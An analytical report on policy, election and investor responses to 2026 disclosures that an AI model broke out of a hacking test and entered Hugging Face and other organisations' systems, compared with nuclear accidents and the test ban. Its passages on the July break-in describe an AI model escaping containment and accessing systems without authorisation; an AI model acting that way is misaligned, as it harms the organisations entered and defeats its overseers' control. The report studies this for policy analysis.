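Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the event that prompted it, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The sponsors probably had most of the text before 21 July, since a bill started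 after that date would presumably have covered such a case.

The influence of the disclosures is clearer in later proposals. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, includes the ability to access secured systems without authorisation in its criteria for superintelligence. Other bills would make developers or operators liable when their AI agents hack somebody. These deal with roughly what happened in July, though Coxon's resignation and the warnings from company executives may have influenced the timing as much as the disclosures did.

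Several laws that people might credit to the disclosures predate them. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, a frontier safety law, on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face's announcement, and the legislature had passed it before the federal draft appeared in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California and New York had enacted their laws in 2025. On 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's admission, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models, but the AI Act had set that date in 2024. The disclosures could at most affect how strictly the Commission uses that power.

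Two California bills date from early 2025, before the July disclosures. SB 813 proposed a role for independent bodies in checking AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. The disclosures could therefore have influenced only amendments and votes in the six weeks before the legislature's session ended on 31 August. The idea of independent checks had already spread before the disclosures, since the June federal draft relied on licensed independent verifiers.

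### The midterms

On 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. An NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), puts the figure at 56%, apparently from the same poll.

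The election result could be the most important effect of the disclosures, if they caused it, because frightened voters would have replaced legislators who wouldn't act with others who might. But the exit poll asked about "AI and data centres", so a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of rogue AI would both have said yes. Polls also get a much bigger response when they name a subject than when they let people choose their own, as Gallup does, and hardly anyone had named AI to Gallup in September. The president's party loses House seats in nearly every midterm anyway. The disclosures may have added to the Democrats' majority, but the exit poll can't show how much.

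Whatever its cause, the majority isn't large enough to overcome a filibuster or a presidential veto. Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. So a frontier AI law in 2027 probably needs either Trump's consent or a much larger Republican revolt than any in the September debate.

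### Data centres as a substitute

In the same election, voters passed over 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which house the computers that run AI. One explanation is substitution, in which people alarmed about one danger act against something nearby that they can see and control. Hardly anybody outside an AI company can do much about a model escaping from a test, but local officials or voters can often block a data centre, which has a known location, needs a permit and may raise the neighbours' bills.

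Events in Congress give this explanation some support. On 16 September, the day after the senators' discouraging remarks about frontier bills, the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would direct state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked the bill on a 57 to 43 vote, three short of the 60 needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

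But the campaign against data centres is older than the July disclosures and has its own causes. Members of Congress introduced bills about the centres' energy costs in April 2026 and their environmental effects in June, and an earlier version of the environmental bill dates from 2024. People can oppose a data centre because of its noise, water use or effect on household bills without having heard of Hugging Face. Some politicians share both concerns. William Lawrence, elected to the House from Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. The older grievances probably explain most of the vote, and substitution explains part of it.

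These measures could slow frontier development, because developers need computing power, which requires buildings and electricity. For now the effect is likely to be small. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so a company that loses a site can usually look for another. If computing power did become scarce, a developer could protect its next training run by giving customers less. Making data centres pay for grid upgrades would raise costs but not stop companies that can afford them. None of these measures would make a developer test a model more carefully, and they would not have affected the July break-in, which ran on existing computers.

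Congress might even end up helping developers build. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would have federal regulators protect households from the costs of data centres, but it would also change environmental reviews, which could speed up infrastructure projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance the bill. A personal newsletter, Senum's *The Foghorn Legislative Brief*, reports that the Senate passed it 62 to 33 ten days later and that it awaits action in the House.

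Substitution can also use up a policy window, because a member who voted for the Ratepayer Protection Act could tell worried constituents that Congress was acting on AI. It's hard to show that this happened in September, though, since the frontier bills weren't heading for a vote anyway.

### Whether disclosure has produced restraint by law

By early December, several proposals would have let the government stop a model or block its release. One of them, by Representative Pramila Jayapal, would require AI companies to hold public charters, much as national banks do (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

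| Proposal | What the government could do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees, while Trahan rewrites it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
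| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development would pause until a new safety agency existed | Introduced in both chambers |
| National AI Charter Act | High-risk systems would need federal approval before release | A framework, not yet a bill |

The first two proposals conflict. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably rule out much of what Lieu wants Homeland Security to do.

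These events offer decent support for the view that disclosure leads to law. In June the main bipartisan draft included no power to halt a model, but by the end of November even Anthropic's chief executive was asking Congress to create one. Trahan's new version would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’* that the midterms and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely. Congress is also slow to act after undisputed disasters. The president signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, about 17 months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989. On that schedule, a law prompted by OpenAI's admission would arrive around December 2027.

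A sceptic would say that none of this binds anybody. The July bills rested largely on earlier work and haven't left committee. The bills that passed a chamber concerned electricity and building permits. The administration introduced a security review of advanced models in early August, but it is voluntary, as is the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. Trump still opposes restrictions, and any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January expires with the old Congress.

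The sceptic is right about 2026. The oil spill comparison is also less encouraging than it looks, because the spill was far more visible than the July break-in and the debate over oil pollution law was already old. Still, the disclosures gave the sponsors of half-finished bills a reason to introduce them and an example to cite, which may matter more in a Congress whose leaders want to legislate.

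Lieu, whom House Democrats elected chair of their caucus in November, says the Kill Switch Act could pass before January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it. A new version without the exemption for structured testing would be fairly good evidence that the July break-in had changed the bill's content as well as the attention it gets.

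## What nuclear accidents did to nuclear power and nuclear weapons testing

The AI disclosures of 2026 are too recent to show whether alarm about a technology lasts long enough to slow it down. Nuclear power has a much longer record. Accidents in 1979, 1986 and 2011 frightened people in dozens of countries, and researchers can compare what each country built before and afterwards. The 1954 scare over nuclear weapons shows how governments respond when they think they need the frightening technology for their defence.

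### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a pump stopped at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, and a valve that had opened to relieve pressure in the reactor failed to close. The control panel didn't show that the valve was still open. The operators didn't realise the reactor was losing water, so they turned off pumps that were cooling it, and about half of the core melted.

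The public heard about the accident the same day but got an accurate picture much later. On the third day, federal regulators recommended an evacuation because they had misunderstood a radiation reading, then withdrew the advice. Engineers did not get a camera into the core until 1984. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) reports that people within 16 kilometres received about 0.08 millisieverts of radiation, while a European typically gets about 2 a year from natural sources. Csereklyei knew of no study that had found an effect on cancer or infant mortality.

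Csereklyei also writes that the same kind of valve had stuck at another American plant, Davis-Besse, 18 months earlier. Engineers there had asked for a notice to go to every similar plant, but the request got lost in the administration.

After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, US utilities cancelled nearly 100 reactor orders, and nobody began building a new reactor in the country for about 30 years. A simple before-and-after comparison overstates how much of this restraint came from fear, because the industry was already in serious trouble. Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, calculated that about 40% of all American reactor cancellations came before 1979. Utilities placed their last new order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

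Utilities had planned for electricity demand to keep growing by about 7% a year, as it had in the 1960s. After the oil shocks it grew by about 3% a year. Utilities normally aim for 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak times, but between 1974 and 1984 they had 27% to 41% more. Interest rates also reached about 20% around 1980, which made it expensive to borrow money to build reactors.

In the earlier equation, S₀ for new orders was already close to zero, so the accident can't explain why orders stopped. It may have kept them from resuming once interest rates fell, but that is much harder to measure.

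The Three Mile Island accident had a clearer effect on reactors already under construction. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports a study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, who found that American reactors under construction in March 1979 and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors and took 2.2 times as long to build. These are overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, so the increase reflects extra work. Regulators applied new safety requirements to half-built plants, and builders sometimes had to tear out completed work.

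Some of that gap, however, continues an older trend. Among the 48 reactors that utilities started between 1967 and 1978 and finished before the accident, costs rose by 190%, according to the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy*. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. New safety rules contributed to these expenses, but so did poor planning and low morale on building sites. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. The most expensive plants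 of the period, under the same regulator, cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that Lovering's team had chosen its data selectively and should have included interest. Including interest would make the delays look even more expensive, but part of the increase would come from the interest rates of 1980, not the accident.

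Poberejsky and Gex (2024) attribute a far larger effect to the Three Mile Island accident, arguing that it halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. They base this estimate on a goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000, but utilities had effectively given up on anything like that before the accident. The estimate is therefore better evidence of the value of nuclear power than of the effect of the accident.

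American nuclear output more than doubled by 1990 because utilities finished many of the plants they had under construction. According to Physics Today, Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019. In 2024 its owner agreed to restart it to supply electricity for Microsoft's data centres.

### Chernobyl

The Soviet government usually kept nuclear accidents quiet. It didn't publicise a partial meltdown at Chernobyl in 1982, and a similar accident near Leningrad in 1975 reportedly stayed secret too. Soviet engineers learned in 1983 that inserting the control rods to shut down this type of reactor could briefly increase its power.

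On 26 April 1986 that flaw helped to destroy Chernobyl's fourth reactor. Officials waited 36 hours before telling local residents. Swedish air monitors then detected the radiation and traced it to the Soviet Union, and Soviet news acknowledged the accident on 28 April (Makarin, Qian and Wang, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, 2024). In Vienna that August, Soviet experts mainly blamed the operators. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers did not give more weight to the reactor's design until 1992.

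Csereklyei (2014), in *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy*, tried to separate the effects of accidents from other influences, using data on 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. In simplified form, the model in her earlier working paper is:

log S = a + b · log S₋₁ + c · log E₋₁ + d · A

S is the reactor capacity a country began building in a given year. S₋₁ and E₋₁ are the capacity it began building and the energy it used the year before. A is 1 in years when an accident still has an influence and 0 otherwise. If d is negative, the country started less construction than its recent building and energy use would predict.

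For Three Mile Island, d was −0.02 across all the countries, statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it was strongly negative for the United States alone. For Chernobyl, d was −0.82, or −0.54 after allowing for a general downward trend. According to the working paper, −0.82 means that there would have been 82% more construction without Chernobyl. But if the logarithms are natural, as they usually are, −0.82 means that construction starts were about 56% lower, and −0.54 means about 42% lower.

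These effects are large, but the method probably exaggerates them. Nobody knows how long an accident influences policy, so Csereklyei ran 30,504 regressions for each country, trying every combination of durations, and kept the one that fitted best. A search like that can find an effect by chance. In her results, a small Swiss accident at Lucens in 1969 had a lasting effect on Russia, which she called highly questionable.

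The effect of Chernobyl also wore off in some countries. In the model, it ended in China in 1995, in India in 1999 and in South Korea in 2005, but it was still present in Germany, Belgium and Canada when the data ended in 2009.

Makarin and colleagues found that the slowdown was much larger in democracies. After Chernobyl, the average democracy with nuclear power added between 0.7 and 1.2 fewer reactors a year, depending on the calculation, while the average for other countries fell by 0.3 at most. But they count reactors when they begin operating, and orders for reactors due to open in 1987 often dated from before 1977. An abrupt drop in 1986 may therefore be partly a delayed result of the cancellations of the 1970s. Democracies, which had most of the world's reactors, would show this effect more strongly.

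Their evidence about lobbying is more persuasive, because it compares the same politicians at different times. They studied 37,203 votes by members of the US Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. After Chernobyl, but not before, members were more likely to vote against nuclear power when they had received more money from fossil fuel companies. In Britain, MPs sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power after the accident, but spoke no more than before about other threats to public safety.

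*The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, a working paper, finds a similar pattern across countries. The slowdown was bigger in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. The fuel companies and unions had a reason to keep acting on the fear after most voters had lost interest, though they hadn't caused it.

### Exit, shutdown and pause

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. A 14-metre wave then flooded the backup generators, which were protected only against waves of up to 5.7 metres. Television viewers around the world soon saw the reactor buildings explode, but TEPCO, the plant's operator, did not confirm until May that three cores had melted. That August, newspapers reported that TEPCO's own staff had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible.

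Governments everywhere had roughly the same information about Fukushima and did very different things with it, as they had after Chernobyl.

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity beforehand | Response | Who could stop a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, after Chernobyl | Under 5% | Voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the last plants closed in 1990 | Voters, directly |
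| France, after Chernobyl | About 65–70% | Kept its reactors but started few new ones | Central government and the state-owned utility |
| Germany, after Fukushima | About a fifth | Closed 8 of 17 reactors at once and the last three in April 2023 | Parliament, under pressure from state elections |
| Japan, after Fukushima | Nearly 30% | All reactors were idle by May 2012, and utilities had restarted 14 by the end of 2024 | The regulator, the courts and, in practice, local governors |
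| China, after Fukushima | About 2% | Suspended approvals of new plants until October 2012 | Central government |

Italy could give up nuclear power because it had little to replace, while France could hardly replace the two-thirds of its electricity that came from reactors. But dependence doesn't explain the other cases. Japan depended on nuclear power more than Germany did but shut down all its reactors faster, while China had almost no nuclear power and kept building reactors.

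Germany had the strongest anti-nuclear movement of the five. Protesters occupied a proposed reactor site at Wyhl in 1975, the Greens entered the federal parliament in 1983, and a coalition that included them agreed a phase-out with the utilities in 2000. In the autumn of 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of about 12 years beyond that plan, then reversed itself within days of the Fukushima accident. The reactors would presumably have closed eventually anyway, so the accident mostly changed when they closed.

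Elections may have affected how quickly governments acted. Baden-Württemberg, a large German state that the Christian Democrats had governed for nearly 60 years, voted 16 days after the earthquake, and the Greens won the state premiership for the first time. After Three Mile Island, Sweden held a referendum that led to a promise to phase out nuclear power by 2010, though most of its reactors were still running that year. The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, whose work Csereklyei discusses, concluded that there would have been no referendum without the accident, and that party leaders were mostly thinking of their own short-term interests. In Japan, elections contributed little to the shutdown. Voters returned the Liberal Democrats, the main party most friendly to nuclear power, to government in December 2012, but the reactors mostly stayed off for years.

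Japan's reactors closed without a law requiring it. Operators must stop each reactor for inspection roughly every 13 months, and after the accident local leaders refused to approve restarts. Utilities then had to meet a new regulator's standards and defend against lawsuits from residents. These veto points were like those that stop bills in Congress, but each one favoured restraint.

Japan also shows that a country can shut down its reactors without good alternatives. Germany had coal and could buy electricity from its neighbours, but Japan has hardly any fuel of its own and had to import expensive gas. This gave later governments a reason to push for restarts but did not prevent the shutdown.

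State control seems to fit the pattern best. In China the central government stopped approvals, checked its plants and started again, and no governor or court could prolong the pause. By 2025 Chinese nuclear output had reached 488 terawatt-hours, 62% of the American figure, according to Pielke. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020), a study of plants around the world, found that giving local governments more authority tended to raise costs and lengthen construction, particularly in highly democratic countries.

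But state control can also end suddenly. Under Ferdinand Marcos, the Philippine government built a nuclear plant at Bataan without much public debate. Lovering notes in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that the new government mothballed it two months after Marcos fell in 1986. Chernobyl happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much the accident influenced the decision.

The countries are too few and too different for anyone to separate these causes properly. The explanation that fits the most cases is the number of veto points outside the central government.

 

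### What the restraint cost

Germany replaced most of its lost nuclear electricity with coal power and imports. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated that this cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because pollution from fossil fuels killed people. They concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the exit worthwhile. A 2019 version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), put the cost at about $12 billion a year, with 1,100 excess deaths a year. The estimate clearly depends on the modelling, but even €3 billion a year is large.

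In Japan, the switch to imported fuel raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that people used less electricity in response, including for heating, and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population, and concluded that the higher prices had caused more deaths than the accident itself.

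Stopping new construction can also leave people relying on older, less safe equipment. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and that such reactors were more likely to have accidents. They estimated that the decline in nuclear construction led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, but warned against taking the number literally.

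The fear may still have been rational, since the world has spent nearly a trillion dollars on cleaning up after Chernobyl and compensating its victims, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The accidents also led to stricter safety measures, which are a form of restraint even where construction continued. Soviet engineers fitted Chernobyl-type reactors with more neutron absorbers and a faster shutdown system, and governments agreed to notify each other of accidents that could affect their neighbours. These measures can also weaken over time. Forty years after Chernobyl, American regulators were considering allowing some new reactors without containment buildings, according to SAN's *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again*.

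### Castle Bravo and the test ban

Csereklyei notes that the atmospheric bomb tests of the 1950s and 1960s exposed most of Europe to radiation doses similar to or higher than those from Chernobyl. The tests also alarmed the public, but governments protected the weapons programmes in a way they did not protect nuclear power.

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was equivalent to 15 million tonnes of TNT, about two and a half times what its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, with 23 men aboard. Ten days after the test, the American authorities announced that some islanders and American personnel had received radiation but were well. The authorities had no control over the boat, which reached its home port on 14 March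 with a sick crew. A Japanese newspaper published the story two days later. The boat's radio operator died in September.

The ash also contained information about the bomb's design that the US government had not meant to disclose. Japanese chemists found uranium-237 in the ash, and from their results the physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out that much of the bomb's power came from a uranium casing.

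Tens of millions of Japanese people signed petitions against nuclear weapons, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing within weeks. The Soviet Union announced a suspension in March 1958, and the United States and Britain joined a moratorium that autumn. All three hurried to finish tests before stopping, so 1958 became the busiest year of testing up to then, with more than 100 explosions.

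The moratorium lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. In October it set off the largest bomb in history, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

Public fear of fallout helped bring the treaty about. President Kennedy spoke of children with leukaemia and bone cancer when he presented it on television. But nine years had passed since Bravo, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given both leaders a more immediate reason to negotiate. Verification determined much of the treaty's scope. Each side could detect atmospheric tests from a distance, but the two sides could not agree on how many inspections they would need to tell underground tests from earthquakes.

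The treaty reduced fallout, although France and China, which hadn't signed, kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. It did very little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more than 700 further tests, all underground, and the world's stockpile of warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and 1986, to about 70,000.

### What carries over to AI

In both the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the Three Mile Island accident, containment failed and nobody was hurt. Three Mile Island had lasting effects even without casualties, but it took place in a town, and more than 100,000 people left their homes. Anyone with the right instrument can detect radiation, which is how Sweden exposed Chernobyl, whereas an AI break-in usually shows up only in the computer records of the victim and the developer. Two of the three organisations that Claude models entered had noticed nothing.

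Local opponents can block a data centre, as they can a reactor, but this protects them less. A Japanese governor who refused a restart kept that reactor off, but a model trained elsewhere can still break into computers in a county that refused a data centre.

The speed of construction matters even more. About 50 American reactors were under construction when new rules followed the Three Mile Island accident, and most of the accident's measurable damage was to those projects. An AI developer can train a model in months, so a law that takes a year and a half to pass will come after the model that prompted it has been replaced. A developer can also resume quickly after a pause, which the American nuclear industry could not do. Its two newest reactors, in Georgia, cost about $35 billion together, partly because few workers had built one before.

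Coal and gas served customers about as well as nuclear power, and their producers were rich enough to lobby for restraint. No industry of that size would obviously profit from a general slowdown in AI. The nearest substitute for a restricted frontier model is usually a competitor's, as when Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model in July. Older models are another substitute, but they may have weaker safeguards, as the ageing reactors did.

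Military rivalry makes AI more like nuclear weapons than nuclear power. Germany could close its reactors without worrying that France would gain a military advantage, but the Speaker of the House has already cited competition with China as a reason not to restrict AI. The test ban succeeded because the rivals could give up the tests it banned without falling behind, and each could check from outside that the others had complied.

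A similar agreement on AI might forbid testing hacking agents on systems connected to the live internet. It would be worth having because it would probably have prevented the July break-in, though it would be harder to verify than a ban on atmospheric explosions. Developers could comply by isolating their tests more carefully while continuing to build more capable models. Outsiders would then see fewer incidents and might worry less. Public campaigning against nuclear weapons declined quickly after 1963, while the arsenals were still growing.

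## How investors react to news of AI danger

American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident because electricity demand was growing slowly, and expensive borrowing helped keep them from starting again. Financial conditions can therefore slow a technology without pressure from voters. Frontier AI developers depend heavily on outside money because they pay for chips and data centres long before the models earn anything. Investors also react to news within hours, much sooner than Congress, which takes years to act.

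### How money could slow a developer, or speed it up

A company that needs cash can sell new shares. If its valuation (what investors think the whole company is worth) falls, it has to give up a larger stake to raise the same amount, but that stake may still be small. A developer raising $30 billion gives up about 2% of itself at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and about 4% if a scandal halves that valuation. Its owners would be angry, but the company could still pay for its next model.

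Debt is a more fragile source of funding. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that SoftBank, a Japanese group that was due to have invested close to $65 billion in OpenAI by October 2026, took out a $10 billion loan backed by its OpenAI stake. Lenders on such loans can usually demand more collateral if the shares lose value, so a collapse in OpenAI's valuation could leave one of its main funders short of money.

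Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, seeking an injunction to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Such an injunction would worry investors more than a fine because it would delay the revenue they are counting on.

Insurers can refuse to cover AI at all. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Both steps came before the Mythos leak, so the disclosures of 2026 can't have caused them. An exclusion mostly hurts a bank or hospital that wants to use an AI agent and would have to pay for its mistakes.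 It matters less to the developer, which has little cover to lose. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had at most $300 million of insurance for AI risks.

Directors can restrain a chief executive, but investors may not support them. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors and most of the staff pressed for his return, and he was back within five days.

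The same news can also lead investors to put in more money. An investor who read in March that Anthropic's unreleased model was far ahead of all others at hacking could reasonably conclude that banks and governments would pay a great deal for it. Higher expected profits raise the developer's valuation, which lets it buy more chips. Investors in rival companies may want those companies to spend more too, so they don't fall behind.

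### Measuring a reaction

Economists usually measure the effect of news on a company with an event study. They estimate how much its shares would have moved anyway, given what the whole market did, and subtract that from what happened:

AR = R − (a + b · Rₘ)

AR is the abnormal return, R is the share's actual return, and Rₘ is the market's return on the same day. b measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and a is the share's usual return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate a and b from an earlier period. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), for example, uses data from 250 to 30 trading days before each event, which keeps last-minute rumours out of the estimates.

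Suppose a listed developer admits that its model broke out of a test, and that day its shares fall 6% while the market falls 2%. If the shares normally move 1.5 times as much as the market, they should have fallen 3%, so the abnormal return is −3%. The next day the shares rise 1% and the market is flat, which brings the two-day total to −2%. If the abnormal return on ordinary days has a standard deviation of 2%, the standard deviation over two days is about 2.8%, so a total of −2% could easily be chance. A headline reporting only the 6% fall would therefore mislead readers about how investors reacted to the disclosure.

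Several things can spoil the result:

- Other news about the company may come out on the same day.
- Word may have spread early, so that some of the reaction comes before the official date.
- Investors may take days to understand what they have read.
- The event may move the whole market, in which case subtracting the market's return removes part of the effect. This is a serious problem for AI, since a few AI companies make up so much of the American indexes.

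Even a large abnormal return doesn't prove that the event caused it, as *Improving Regression-based Event Study Analysis Using a Topological Machine-learning Method* (2019) points out. The return also measures only what shareholders expect to gain or lose. A developer's shares might fall because investors expect it to slow down, or because they expect it to carry on and get sued.

### Three industrial accidents

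General Public Utilities, which owned Three Mile Island, cut its dividend within a month of the accident and stopped paying one in 1980. It had $300 million of insurance for a clean-up that cost about $1 billion. Two 1983 event studies, one by Robert Bowen, Richard Castanias and Lane Daley and the other by Joanne Hill and Thomas Schneeweis, found that other utilities' shares fell too, particularly those of companies that relied on nuclear power. Investors seem to have expected new rules for the whole industry, and they were right, since the reactors then under construction ended up costing far more than earlier ones.

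In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Within days the company lost more than a quarter of its market value, close to $1 billion. Walter Blacconiere and Dennis Patten studied 47 other chemical companies in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (1994) and found that their shares also fell significantly. The fall was smaller for companies that had already written more about their environmental record in their annual reports. Investors may have taken the fuller reporting as a sign that those companies were better prepared for regulation. This suggests that a record of openness can limit a company's losses when a competitor has an accident.

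By the end of 1985, Union Carbide's shares had risen above their price before the Bhopal gas leak, largely because another chemical company, GAF, was trying to buy Union Carbide. In 1989 Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million, about half the market value it had lost in the first days after the leak.

Boeing is a more recent example. A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 with 189 people aboard, and Boeing's shares fell nearly 7% that day. By 1 March 2019 they had reached a record high. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia nine days later, killing 157. Over the next two trading days Boeing's shares fell about 11% while the S&P 500 index rose almost 2%, an abnormal return of about −13% if Boeing normally moves in line with the market. Regulators were grounding the aircraft on those days, so investors were probably reacting to the grounding as much as to the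 crash. This time Boeing's shares had not recovered by the end of the year. They ended 2019 roughly where they had started it, while those of Airbus, its main competitor, gained more than half.

Investors treated the first Boeing crash as bad luck, although it was the best warning available. They also treated the problem as limited to Boeing, whereas shares in nuclear utilities and chemical companies fell after accidents at other companies in their industries. Boeing's case may have differed because airlines could buy from Airbus instead, and investors did not expect regulators to ground Airbus's planes.

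### News about capability

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. On 27 January the American chip maker Nvidia lost 17% of its value, about $590 billion, as investors worried that developers would need fewer expensive chips. It was the largest one-day loss by any company in the history of the American stock market. The S&P 500 fell 1.5%, mostly because Nvidia was such a large part of the index. The week's delay shows how hard it is to date an event, since anyone measuring the reaction on 20 January would have missed it. Nvidia recovered about 9% on 28 January. Within a fortnight Alphabet and Amazon had announced record spending plans, mostly for AI infrastructure, so the loss did not visibly slow investment in it.

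In early 2026, news from Anthropic affected a different group of companies. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) reports abnormal returns around three dates. The clearest pattern came around 24 February, when prices fell most sharply for service vendors, which have the most to lose if AI agents speed up the modernisation of old computer systems. Assuming the study used natural logarithms, trading was about twice its normal level for both the vendors and the comparison companies, whose prices didn't fall as sharply. The study describes its results as exploratory.

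Shares in AI-related companies do better than others around most AI model releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* covers 29 model releases by frontier developers. From the day before a release to the day after, the shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by about 1.1%, after adjusting for overall market movements. For 36 releases by other developers, the gap was only about 0.3%.

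In theory, a new AI model should raise long-term interest rates if it makes investors think they are more likely to be much richer or dead soon. People who expect either have little reason to save, and less saving means higher rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found the opposite in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* Around the dates of 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025, yields on American government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner.

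In a simple model, the average fall means that investors lowered their estimate of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. It seems odd that faster progress towards general AI would make extreme outcomes less likely. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, such as the gains from AI going to wealthy households that save a lot and buy safe bonds.

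Their sample consisted almost entirely of closed models, which only the developer can run or modify. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added models that anyone can download, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the effects cancelled out in the pooled sample. Fear of misuse could explain the rise, since users can strip the safeguards from an open model, but companies might also borrow more when they can run models themselves. Björkegren also calculated that the closed releases of 2023 and 2024 would together have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, which is implausibly large given that the average was about 4.25%.

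These effects matter little to a developer's budget, since 0.1 percentage points on a $10 billion loan is $10 million a year. Both studies also cover product launches before 2026, so they measure how investors respond to information about capabilities, but not how they respond to a disclosed break-in.

### News about safety

An event study of the July and August disclosures would be hard because neither of the two main developers was publicly traded at the time. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and OpenAI is still not listed. SoftBank's shares are a rough substitute for OpenAI's.

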